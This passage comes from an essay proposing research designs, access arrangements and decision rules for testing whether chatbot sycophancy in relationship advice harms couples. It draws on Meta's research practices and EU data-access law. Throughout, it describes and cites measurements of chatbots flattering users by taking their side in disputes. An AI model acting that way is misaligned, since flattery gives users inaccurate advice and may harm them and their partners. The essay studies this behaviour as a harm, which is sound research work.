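Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, described similar decisions about other research to the US Senate. He said that lawyers reviewed work on sensitive subjects at every stage, and often told him a study could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. In August 2026 a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that Meta should not release its research on users because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The coverage of the potato comparison showed that people do misread research, but critics could correct those mistakes only because the study was public.

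### Independence by permission

Meta was more open with a group of outside academics who studied Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. Its employees ran the analyses because the academics could not see the raw data. The teams registered their plans in advance, and the academics had final say over the papers' text. The large Facebook and Instagram deactivation trial came out of this project and reported that people felt slightly better after leaving, much the same kind of finding that Project Mercury did not publish.

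*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless treats the project as a warning. The two academic leads already had ties to Meta. They could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier data-sharing programme with the company, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, called this "independence by permission". He judged the studies trustworthy but did not think other collaborations should copy the arrangement.

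During the study period, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. They call the measures secret, but probably not all 63 were, since Facebook had announced some emergency steps at the time. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are still fair, but they describe Facebook when it had less harmful content than usual. A chatbot company could cause the same problem if, halfway through a trial of flattery, it instructed its model to be more even-handed about quarrels.

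A company can also mislead readers by publishing only its favorable results, even if every number is accurate. Suppose a chatbot feature lowers users' satisfaction with their relationships by 0.05 SD, and the company runs 20 trials, each with a standard error of 0.05 SD. About three of them will show a gain by chance. If the company publishes only those, readers will see an average gain of about 0.03 SD from a harmful feature. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta has published research suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. Those findings may all be true, but nobody outside the company knows what else it tested.

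Choices about analysis can have a similar effect. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, one Meta study of well-being counted benefits as significant at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. The 2020 project used a much stricter method, which corrected for the number of outcomes. Under that method, a fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform was not significant, though it would have been at p < 0.1. This difference is a good reason for someone other than the company to set the threshold before anyone sees the data. It isn't evidence that anyone planned it, since the correction was good practice and different teams ran the two studies years apart.

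Even generous access can leave researchers with incomplete data. Researchers in the earlier data-sharing programme waited almost two years for their data. After they had produced several papers, the data turned out to omit nearly half of the users with identifiable political preferences. There is no sign that Meta omitted them on purpose, but the researchers had no other data to check against. In a newer project with the Center for Open Science, Meta will give four laboratories data about teenagers but not the content they saw. A similar arrangement for chatbots would be almost useless for studying their advice about conflicts, because the data would show that a woman sent 40 messages on a Tuesday night but not that the chatbot called her partner disrespectful.

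### What AI companies have published

OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT covered roughly a million conversations without anyone reading them. Because it counted messages, it doesn't measure the share of users who ask about a quarrel. But the researchers also matched about 130,000 users to information about their jobs, inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. OpenAI therefore already has a way to link chat records to outside data without showing researchers anyone's messages.

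The company and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use by running classifiers over more than three million conversations and surveying more than 4,000 users. They found that a small group of heavy users accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations. This finding helps researchers decide whom to study, but the survey could not separate the effects of heavy use from its causes and did not include users' partners.

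Anthropic studied advice more directly in 2025, when it examined about 4.5 million Claude conversations and classed 2.9% as seeking support, advice or companionship. A model summarised each conversation without identifying details, a program grouped similar summaries, and staff saw only the groups. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive as these conversations went on. But this is weak evidence about their relationships, because someone may feel better by the end of a chat even if the advice harms their relationship.

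Outsiders can read Anthropic's description of the grader that found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, but they can't run it on the same conversations or compare its labels with their own. They therefore can't tell whether 25% is too low because the grader tends to classify flattery as kindness, or too high because it classifies justified support as flattery.

The AI companies deserve some credit. Anthropic published an unflattering figure about its own product, and OpenAI helped publish evidence that people who use ChatGPT more tend to be worse off. Both could easily publish more. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It could just as easily report the share of users who ask about a dispute each month.

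### Getting conversations without the company

Researchers can collect some conversations without asking a company for permission.

| Route | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Donated chat histories | Real conversations with dates, sometimes going back years | Deleted chats, and people too embarrassed to share |
| Browser extensions | Conversations as they happen, with a chance to survey people soon afterwards | Many phone conversations, and people who refuse to install one |
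| Public datasets | Very many conversations at almost no cost | What happened next, and often the newest models |
| Test accounts | The same quarrel put to every chatbot, week after week | Real users |

ChatGPT lets users download their history, and European law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, argues that histories donated to researchers could help research on AI avoid the delays that held back research on social media. But people's willingness to donate may depend on what happened to their relationship. Suppose that after asking a chatbot about a quarrel, 700 people make up and 300 do not. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second donate their chats, the researchers get chats from 210 people who made up and 30 who did not. In that sample, 12.5% did not make up, compared with 30% of everyone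 who asked.

Paying people makes them more likely to share their data, but some still won't. In the trial of giving up AI, only about half of the participants shared their ChatGPT records. Browser extensions also depend on the company tolerating them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had collected political advertisements through an extension that volunteers installed.

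Masiello, whose firm advises several AI companies, also argues that chat logs are easier to share than social media data because they involve only the user. That may be true of chats about homework, but a chat about a quarrel also involves the other person. The woman's chat describes her partner's forgetfulness and his shrug, and may mention his drinking or debts, none of which he agreed to share with researchers. People who know the couple would still recognize him if his name were removed, and asking for his permission would reveal that she had consulted a chatbot.

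A better solution is to score the conversation on the donor's computer. A program could record that the chatbot took the user's side in four of six replies, show her the result and, if she agrees, send only those numbers. Dutch researchers have built donation software that processes files locally. Researchers studying chatbot advice could then read complete conversations only from a small group in which both people in the relationship had agreed.

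Public datasets offer less protection. WildChat, one of the largest, contains about a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The users consented, but the partners and relatives they wrote about did not, and nobody can withdraw a dataset once thousands of people have downloaded it. The users also came through a website for people interested in AI, so they may not be typical, and researchers cannot contact them to ask how a quarrel ended.

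Researchers can avoid the privacy problem by using test accounts and invented couples. Every week, they could describe the same 500 quarrels to each chatbot, once from each partner's side. If a chatbot sides with the woman when she describes a missed dinner and with the man when he describes it, it is favoring whoever asks. Researchers should test the ordinary app as well as the version for programmers, because the two can have different instructions. These tests would detect a sudden rise in flattery within days, but they could not show how many people had received the flattering advice or what they did with it.

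### What the law provides

The strongest legal right to data is in the European Union. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in this category. Researchers therefore cannot use the designation to obtain data about Claude. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

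Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers two kinds of access. The first covers data that anyone can see on a service, so it is of little use for studying private ChatGPT conversations. The second lets approved researchers request non-public data to study "systemic risks", which include gender-based violence and serious harm to mental well-being. Advice that endangers someone leaving a violent partner would fit well, but researchers would find it harder to justify a request to study advice that makes an ordinary couple slightly less happy.

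A researcher applies to a national regulator, which for OpenAI is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure, according to the European Commission (2025). If the regulator approves the request, OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes because it doesn't have the data or because sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then decides whether to make those changes and, under European Commission rules, how the researcher gets access. This is a major improvement on the 2020 collaboration, in which Meta approved the study designs.

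The process is still new. The European Board for Digital Services announced that regulators would begin assessing applications when the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting in May 2026 to help launch the first requests. AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

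It is unclear whether Article 40 covers advice. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation does not cover most of the chatbot's conversations. If so, the rules would apply when a user asks ChatGPT to find a couples counsellor nearby, but perhaps not when she asks whether her partner was in the wrong.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are more hopeful. They point out that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and any "related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network and not its messaging service. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which doesn't settle whether the chat function is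 covered. Researchers could test this in January with a modest request, such as for the dates of model changes and monthly counts of conversations about partner violence.

American law gives researchers much less. New York requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Neither law gives researchers access to conversations, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT may not always count as a companion chatbot.

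The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission keeps most of what it receives confidential, although it can publish a summary. Its last big report of this kind on social media companies came out almost four years after it sent the orders.

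Lawsuits can force companies to disclose more data, but slowly and only on matters relevant to the case. Project Mercury's pilot results became public this way, five years after Meta's scientists had them. In a copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to give the opposing lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, over OpenAI's objection that this invaded users' privacy. The order shows that a company can prepare chat records on that scale for outsiders, but the lawyers are looking for copied newspaper articles, so their work won't show how couples are doing.

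### An arrangement that could work

Researchers could count conversations and score replies without reading anybody's messages. British researchers already study NHS patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. They write their code using dummy data, the system runs it on the real records, and they receive only summary results. A public log lists every analysis. For chatbots, researchers could test a scoring method on invented quarrels and then send it to a secure environment that runs it on real conversations. A national statistics office or a group of universities should run this environment and release results only for groups of at least 100 users.

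Outsiders would also need a way to check that no data were missing. Auditors could open a thousand ordinary accounts, hold scripted arguments with the chatbot, and see whether those conversations appeared in the counts. If the academics in Meta's data-sharing programme had been able to run such a test, they might have found the missing users before writing their papers.

Each company should keep a public log of changes that could affect personal advice. The log would cover hidden instructions, memory and temporary measures as well as new models. Each entry would list the time of the change, the countries and share of users affected, and the model's scores on a fixed set of quarrels before and after the change. If publishing a full entry would help someone get round a safety measure, the company could show it to the auditors and publish a shorter version.

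Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that independent boards with no competing interests decide who may use such data. For conflict advice, a board should include statisticians, privacy experts, a couples counsellor and someone who works with victims of domestic violence. The company could tell the board that a project was impractical, but it would have no vote. The board would register every project, including the company's own experiments on relationship advice, before the analysis began. It should also require the main analysis to use conversations from after registration, because a company could otherwise look at old data first and propose only studies whose results would suit it.

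Before publication, the company would get 30 days to point out personal information or a security risk. The board would decide what to remove, and the researchers would publish the rest, whatever the results. If a company stopped an experiment early, as Meta did with Project Mercury, the register would still list the experiment and the reason for stopping it.

Learning what happened to people requires their consent. The company would show a neutral invitation to a study of daily life to some users who had raised a dispute and some who had not, so that the invitation would not reveal who had raised one. Each user who agreed would receive a random code. An independent survey team would store the code with the user's answers, and the company would store it with the user's chats, so neither would have both. The secure environment would use the codes to join the survey answers to the sycophancy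 scores, then delete the codes.

If she said in private that it was safe to invite her partner, the survey team could do so, and he would decide for himself whether to take part. In a country such as Denmark, where public registers cover the whole population, the couple could also let researchers link their answers to later records of divorce or a change of address.

Few people will agree to take part. If only one in 500 did, as in the 2020 Facebook trial, a study that needed 780 users to detect a difference of 0.2 SD would have to invite 390,000. A study of separations that needed 42,000 couples would have to invite at least 21 million, which perhaps only the largest companies could do. The people who agreed would not be typical, but researchers could use the secure environment to compare their conversations with everyone else's. Ordinary surveys don't allow this comparison because they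 collect almost no information about the people who refuse.

### The companies' objections

Privacy is the companies' strongest objection. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and most never imagined that a researcher might include them in a count. Companies can also point to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users from an academic who had collected them through a quiz app. Platforms restricted researchers' access afterward. The proposed arrangement would not let anyone copy conversations, and it should let users opt out of being counted. Some risk would remain, because a software error could still expose someone and a partner described in a chat could not opt out.

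Companies will also object that a second copy of the conversations would give hackers a second target. Researchers can avoid this by sending their code to run on the company's own servers instead of copying the conversations. Everyone then has to trust the company to run the code on all the data, which makes the auditors' scripted quarrels even more important. Companies could keep model weights and other trade secrets private, since none of these studies needs them.

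The computing should be fairly cheap. Scoring a million conversations would cost $1,000 if the average conversation is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and a small model costs $0.50 per million tokens. Staff, security and surveys would cost far more, probably millions of dollars a year. Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, while American federal grants for misinformation research came to $267 million over four years. A levy on the largest companies could pay for the system, and smaller firms could be exempt until they reach the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users.

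Companies may stop studying harm if they have to register every study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that compulsory publication could have this effect. The board would therefore need the power to commission studies itself, so that companies couldn't avoid unwelcome findings by not doing the research.

A company could agree to all this voluntarily, which would be quicker than waiting for a law. But it could later withdraw access, as Meta did in 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public posts. A voluntary agreement should therefore run for at least five years, with the money paid in advance to the organisation that runs the secure environment. In Europe, regulators could give the arrangement legal force if they decide that Article 40 covers ChatGPT's conversations. Elsewhere, legislators would have to create a similar right of access.

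## Which studies should come first, and how much evidence is enough to act?

A panel of couples should come first, because data on how couples are getting on before the next chatbot launch can't be collected afterwards. A randomised trial of a less sycophantic chatbot would be the most informative study, but it needs a company's help and will take longer to arrange. Two other designs would fill gaps these leave.

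| | Holdout trial | Encouragement trial | Standing panel | Register study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do couples do better if the chatbot flatters less? | Do couples do better if they ask a person instead? | What happens to couples when chatbots change? | Do differences show up years later? |
| Unit | Couple | Couple | Couple | Couple |
| Comparison | New version or current one, at random | Offer of a free helpline or no offer, at random | Before and after a change, for couples it did and did not affect | The random groups from the two trials |
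| Outcomes | Both partners' satisfaction, safety, separation | The same, and whom they asked | Monthly satisfaction, conflict and advice, with scored transcripts | Divorce, moving apart, recorded violence |
| Duration | Six months per couple | Six months per couple | At least three years | Five to ten years |
| Main weakness | Compares two chatbots, not a chatbot with none | Few people may change whom they ask | Couples choose their own chatbots | Results arrive after the chatbot is obsolete |

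### Making a live chatbot flatter less

The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) suggests switching off a feature such as automatic scrolling for some volunteers and comparing them with others who keep it. A chatbot company could test flattery the same way by building a version that takes the user's side less readily in disputes and giving it to half of the participating couples. The other half would keep the current version and serve as the comparison group.

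The company should randomise couples rather than individual users, since both partners may have accounts. A survey team would enrol each couple and question both partners about the relationship. The company would then wait until one partner asked the chatbot about a dispute between them, and assign the couple to a version of the chatbot before it replied. Both groups would have used the same product until then, so the version could not have influenced who asked.

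A trial that lowers sycophancy is easier to justify ethically than one that raises it. Couples in the holdout get the advice they would have got anyway, and the others get a version that the company hopes is better. Raising sycophancy would expose people to something researchers already suspect is harmful. Withholding the new version from the holdout is acceptable only while nobody knows whether it is better. A franker chatbot might seem cold to someone who is upset, or persuade a frightened woman to see her partner's side when she needs to leave. Both versions should therefore respond the same way to any mention of violence or threats, and domestic violence workers should test them before the trial begins.

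The partner has to consent too, because the advice is about him. As in the access arrangement, the survey team would contact him only if the user said in private that it was safe, and would not reveal in the invitation whether she had asked a chatbot about him. The team would explain in the invitation that the study might change how an AI system answers either of them, and that a program might score conversations in which they mention each other. If he declined, the couple would not take part. He could also withdraw after agreeing, without giving a reason. At the end, the team would tell both of them exactly what the company had varied.

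The Bradford trial of social media limits offers a partial model for preregistration. Its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), appeared two months before recruitment was due to start. The entry names one main outcome, anxiety on a particular questionnaire after six weeks, and lists risks such as bullying of pupils who miss social events. Pupils in the control group install the same app, but for them it only tracks use. However, the July entry had no statistical analysis plan attached, and analysis choices divided Orben and Przybylski from Twenge and Haidt.

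Researchers running the chatbot trial should publish such a plan before the first couple enrols. The two main outcomes would be each partner's satisfaction after six months, with the smallest effect of interest set at 0.1 SD for each. Researchers would analyse every couple in the group the company assigned them to, even if they later switched to a rival chatbot. The plan would also list apologies, separations and reports of violence as further outcomes, and define the crisis, strained and calm groups.

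With two main outcomes, each needs a stricter significance threshold, which raises the 15.7 in the earlier sample-size formula to 19.0. If satisfaction before and after correlates at 0.7, the number of couples needed in each group is:

n = 19.0 × (1 − 0.7²) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 970

If a third of couples drop out, the trial must assign about 2,900 couples. If 40% of enrolled couples bring a dispute to the chatbot during the study, about 7,300 must enrol. If one invited user in 500 joins with a partner, the company must send about 3.6 million invitations. A null result from a trial this size would be informative, because if the estimated effect were zero, its confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to +0.07 SD, short of the threshold on both sides.

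Even so, such a trial could miss harm from flattery, because the new version would change only some replies. Suppose each couple brings four disputes to the chatbot in six months, and the new version cuts the share of flattering conversations from 25% to 10%. The average couple then has 0.4 flattering conversations instead of 1. For average satisfaction to rise by 0.1 SD, avoiding one flattering conversation would have to raise a couple's satisfaction by 0.17 SD months later, which is a lot to expect from one chat. A null result would therefore show that this product change made little difference, but flattery could still be harmful. The company should make the two versions as different as it safely can. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD instead of 0.1 SD would take four times as many couples.

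A pilot would show how different the versions are in practice. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues ran pilots with 894 people in three countries before planning the global trial described in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (2025). In a chatbot pilot, a program could score the replies and users could rate them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People who used chatbots built to be highly sycophantic rated them 2.32 standard deviations higher on it than other people rated less sycophantic ones. Changes to a real product will be subtler, and participants in the *Science* experiments often mistook flattery for objectivity, so users' ratings can't replace the program's scores.

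Many users may prefer the version that flatters them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best. Some people given the franker version may therefore switch to a rival, which would weaken the comparison and cost the company money. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which tested researchers' changes to social media algorithms, measured minutes of use as well as survey outcomes. The chatbot trial should also report use, so that a company can't claim without evidence that honesty would ruin it.

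Companies will probably release new models during the trial. They should apply each update to both groups, so that the chatbots differ only in how much they flatter users. Otherwise the holdout group would be using an outdated chatbot, and any improvement in the new one would look like a benefit of frankness.

An independent board, including someone who works with victims of domestic violence, should decide when to stop the trial. It would review every report of serious harm as it arrived and could pause the trial over a single case if the new version had clearly contributed. Stopping early for good results requires more caution, because testing the results five times at the usual threshold would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. The board should therefore test them only once before the end, at the halfway point, and stop for benefit only if a result that strong would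 occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Otherwise the trial ends six months after the last couple is assigned, and the holdout gets whichever version did better.

### From the trial to a whole society

The couples who volunteer for the trial will probably be happier than other couples who ask chatbots about quarrels. Suppose less flattery raises satisfaction by 0.3 SD among couples in crisis and 0.05 SD among the rest. If a tenth of the volunteers are in crisis, the average gain in the trial is 0.075 SD. If 40% of all couples who ask are in crisis, the average gain across all of them is 0.15 SD, twice as large. Researchers could estimate how many of all these couples are in crisis by comparing volunteers' conversations with everyone else's under the access arrangement described earlier.

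The next step is to multiply the effect by the share of couples who ask chatbots for advice. If flattery lowers these couples' scores by 0.1 SD and they make up a tenth of a country's 60 million couples, the average drop across all couples is only 0.01 SD. But the affected couples include 12 million people, and if all their scores drop equally, about 130,000 more of them fall into severe distress.

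This multiplication assumes that the advice affects nobody outside the couples who ask. Felton describes four ways in which social media could harm people who don't use it: users share content with them, low mood spreads between friends, abstainers get left out, and institutions adapt to a world where everyone is online. Chatbots could have similar effects in most of these ways. For example, a man might read a chatbot's advice aloud to his brother, and friends might stop offering to listen. Felton argues that trials that randomise whole groups could be invaluable for studying widespread access to generative AI.

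After the couples trial, a company could measure some of this by giving the franker version to 10% of users in some randomly chosen cities and 90% in others. Survey teams would compare people who kept the old version in both kinds of city. If those in the 90% cities were happier with their relationships, they would be benefiting from other people's franker advice. But friendships cross city boundaries, and habits such as calling a sister may take years to change.

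A man who has heard from a chatbot for two years that he is usually right may need more than six months of franker answers to doubt it. The trial should therefore report results separately for new chatbot users, who have less to unlearn.

### Sending some couples to a person instead

An encouragement trial could show whether couples would be better off asking someone else, which the holdout trial can't. It would randomly assign an offer or reminder instead of the behaviour itself. For example, half the couples might get free access to a late-night helpline staffed by trained counsellors, with a reminder to call it before asking a chatbot. Nobody would have to stop using the chatbot, which makes the trial easier to justify than a ban.

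Many participants will ignore the encouragement. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four experiments, with more than 870 participants in total, in which researchers asked young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The vast majority of those asked to cut back exceeded their limits. Their mental health didn't improve, but the experiments tested only the request to cut back, so they can't show what keeping to the limit would do.

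If the helpline offer leads 15% of couples to change whom they ask for advice, and that change raises their satisfaction by 0.2 SD, the average difference between the groups is only 0.03 SD. Detecting that would take about 17,000 couples in each group, or about half as many after adjusting for earlier satisfaction. The trial should therefore recruit people who have recently asked a chatbot about a quarrel, and start with a pilot to find an offer that people accept.

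The helpline could also attract people who would otherwise have asked nobody. If it helped them, the group offered it would do better even if chatbot advice were harmless. Researchers should ask everyone beforehand whom they usually turn to, and analyse regular chatbot users separately. Even then, the result would apply only to people willing to call a counsellor, and researchers could not use it to judge the effect of asking a sister instead.

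### A panel that starts before the next launch

Researchers would question both partners in a standing panel of about 5,000 couples every month and collect scores from the transcripts they chose to donate. If a fifth of the couples asked chatbots about their quarrels, and a product change reached half of that group, researchers could compare 500 couples with 500. After adjusting for earlier satisfaction, they could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13 SD. The panel would also show how many couples ask chatbots about disputes, which researchers can't learn from message counts.

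Couples who switch chatbots by choice may differ from those who don't, so the panel would be most useful when a company chose at random who got a new version first. Monthly questions about quarrels might also change how couples behave. To check, researchers could question a random tenth of the couples only twice a year. They should keep following both people after a separation, since losing them would make the panel look happier than it was.

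Register studies can follow the couples from both trials for years at little cost, if the participants agree. Because the groups were formed at random, a later difference in divorce or recorded violence would be much easier to interpret than a national trend. But most of the holdout would get the franker version after the trial, so a register study could show only lasting effects of the months when the groups differed. With about 2,900 couples, it would detect only very large differences in divorce.

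### Getting opponents to agree on the test

Researchers who disagree about social media usually publish separate studies and then criticise each other's methods. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that opponents design a study together, which he called adversarial collaboration. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania requires the two sides to describe each other's views fairly, agree beforehand on a test that could change their minds, and publish the result together whoever turns out to be right.

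*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found them harder than ordinary research, particularly at the start, but thought the results were better. Conflicts were usually minor, and few people abandoned their theories. One participant said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." The researchers had contacted 87 people, and nobody whose collaboration had collapsed replied, so adversarial collaboration is probably less pleasant than these accounts suggest.

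The social media dispute has produced some milder forms of cooperation. In *Collaborative Review Docs*, Haidt (2024) invited other academics to point out omissions and errors in his shared lists of studies. The lists make the evidence easier to find, but they don't commit anyone to a test.

A larger effort produced Capraro, Globig and colleagues' *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*. Its organisers took 26 claims from *The Anxious Generation*, asked experts to rate them, and revised a summary of the evidence for each claim until everyone accepted it or three rounds had passed. According to After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, two-thirds of the experts thought it was probably true that heavy use can cause social deprivation, but the final summary said only that the strength and direction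 of any effect likely depended on individual and social factors.

The experts were more definite about sleep, and 97.6% agreed that there is evidence that heavy use can cause some problems. Haidt and Rausch, who took part, stress that for every claim more experts chose "probably true" than "probably false". But the organisers recruited partly by asking experts to suggest others, so these proportions may not represent the field. The exercise also produced no new data. The experts worked out what they could jointly say about existing studies, whereas participants in an adversarial collaboration have to agree in advance on what a new study's results would mean.

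Ferguson, whom Haidt's side attacked over his average of 27 social media experiments, doubts that adversarial collaborations will become common. In Clark and Ferguson's *Adversarial Collaborations*, he argues that scholars who have worked hard to destroy each other won't want to spend several stressful years together. In his experience, these collaborations work best among people who like each other and don't mind being wrong. The psychologist Lee Jussim replies that this is a practical difficulty, not an objection to the idea. He recommends combining adversarial collaborations with registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results.

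Ferguson's pessimism is a reason to start early with chatbots, while few researchers have reputations to defend. A researcher who expects flattery to damage relationships and one who doubts it could run the holdout trial together, with a neutral statistician to settle disputes. Both would sign a statement of what they would conclude if the partners' satisfaction rose by more than 0.1 SD, and what they would conclude if the whole interval was below that threshold. They could first run a cheaper test of whether flattery or disapproval caused the effect in the *Science* experiments.

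### The case for acting sooner

The holdout trial would take at least a year, and by then millions more people will have asked chatbots about their partners. Good causal evidence takes years to collect, and the product changes in the meantime. Orben and Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that research has become too slow for products like these. In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben notes that TikTok gained 17.7 million monthly users in Britain, 26% of the population, within two years of its launch there.

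Orben and her coauthor describe a cycle that benefits technology companies. Firms release products before testing them properly and leave academics to study the harms without enough money or data. The academics can't produce strong evidence in time, so governments hesitate to regulate, and firms have little reason to pay for better research. Orben spent years showing how weak the evidence against social media was, which makes her support for acting earlier somewhat more persuasive.

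Their main proposal, "minimum viable evidence", is that policymakers should require less evidence before testing remedies when nobody can quickly produce adequate safety information about a product. Panels of affected people, members of the public or rapid expert "science courts" could decide how much evidence is enough. According to the University of Cambridge, even less would be required if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, so companies could no longer protect themselves through secrecy.

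The proposal reduces the evidence needed to test a remedy but leaves the standard for banning a product unchanged. A holdout trial tests a remedy for flattery and measures the harm at the same time. The evidence that flattery changes what people intend to do is already strong enough to justify such a trial.

Orben and Matias also want public registers where people can report harm, as drivers do with car faults. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how such reports could feed a list of possible harms. Severe harms would go on the list before anyone had confirmed them, then move up, down or off it as evidence came in. Reports that chatbots had persuaded people to return to violent partners would belong near the top even if there were only a few. Like the journalists' divorce stories, a register can reveal a kind of harm that no questionnaire covered, but it can't show how common that harm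 is.

Companies could be required to do more about their chatbots as the level of concern rises. After credible reports, a company would have to measure how often its chatbot flatters people in disputes. If experiments showed that the chatbot worsened users' intentions, the company would have to run a holdout trial and share the data. If partners' reports then showed harm, it would have to fix the product or prove that the fix made things worse.

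### The case for waiting

Przybylski, Orben's former collaborator, is more worried about acting on weak evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares three American reports on social media and teenagers published between 2023 and 2024. Together the reports cited 617 academic sources, of which less than 1% overlapped. One report, by the National Academies, found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes teenagers' health across the population. Another, by the Surgeon General, called for stricter age limits.

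Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that overstated evidence can lead to ineffective or harmful rules and can make the public lose trust in scientists. Odgers adds that blaming social media might distract people from the real causes of teenagers' distress. Australia's age limit shows that a rule can take effect without changing behaviour much.

A rule about chatbots could also take away something useful. Carina, one of the young adults Wan and Hwang interviewed, said AI hadn't changed her relationship much but had made her "less harsh" in conversation. If the law stopped mainstream chatbots from discussing relationships, she might lose that help, and others might move to an obscure chatbot with no protections.

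The three reports disagreed partly because they applied different burdens of proof. The National Academies asked whether research had shown social media to be harmful, while the Surgeon General was concerned that research hadn't shown it to be safe. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* describes how Haidt and Rausch similarly distinguish whether a product is safe for an ordinary user from whether it caused a historical trend. A company shouldn't need proof that chatbots have raised the divorce rate before it fixes advice that harms the couples who get it.

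### Setting the bar for each action

After Babel compares the choice to standards of proof in law. Criminal courts demand near-certainty because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Civil courts ask only which side is probably right, because a mistake either way costs about the same. Parents may take precautions against a product even if it is probably safe. The underlying rule is to act when:

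probability of harm > C ÷ (B + C)

Here B is the benefit of acting if the harm is real, and C is the loss from acting if it isn't. When they are equal, the threshold is 50%, as in a civil court. Suppose a panel judges that training a chatbot to flatter less would bring a benefit of 9 if flattery harms couples and a loss of 1 if it doesn't. The company should then act once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. If stopping chatbots from discussing relationships would bring a benefit of 10 but a loss of 30, the threshold is 75%.

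Kucharski notes in *Do we need more 'aluminium-standard' evidence?* that some groups demand gold-standard evidence for policies they oppose but accept anecdotes for those they support. Publishing a table like this one before the results arrive would make that double standard harder to apply.

| Result | What it would justify | What it would not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in intentions only: flattered users are less willing to apologise, but neither partner is worse off at six months | Cheap changes to reduce flattery, and continued follow-up | Legal limits on relationship advice |
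| Harm in partner reports: partners of flattered users are at least 0.1 SD less satisfied | A legal limit on flattery in disputes, with independent testing | A ban on relationship advice, since the trial compared two chatbots |
| Harm confined to a few, such as couples in crisis | Different handling of those conversations, easier access to human help, and a review of severe cases | The same restrictions for everyone |
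| No effect above the agreed minimum: the whole interval is short of 0.1 SD for both partners | No new rules on flattery for ordinary quarrels, and a repeat after major product changes | A claim that the advice is safe for people with violent partners |
| A benefit: couples do better with chatbot advice than with the alternative tested | Keeping the advice available and finding out which features help | Weaker protections for people at risk |

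Either trial could show the benefit in the last row. If couples in the encouragement trial did worse after being offered a helpline, chatbot advice might be better than its critics think. If the holdout group did better than couples with the franker chatbot, companies should stop reducing flattery in that way.

Some results will fit none of the rows. For example, the interval for the partner's satisfaction might run from a gain of 0.05 SD to a loss of 0.15 SD. It would still be reasonable then to reduce flattery, which requires little evidence, but not to impose a ban. The money would be better spent on a larger trial.
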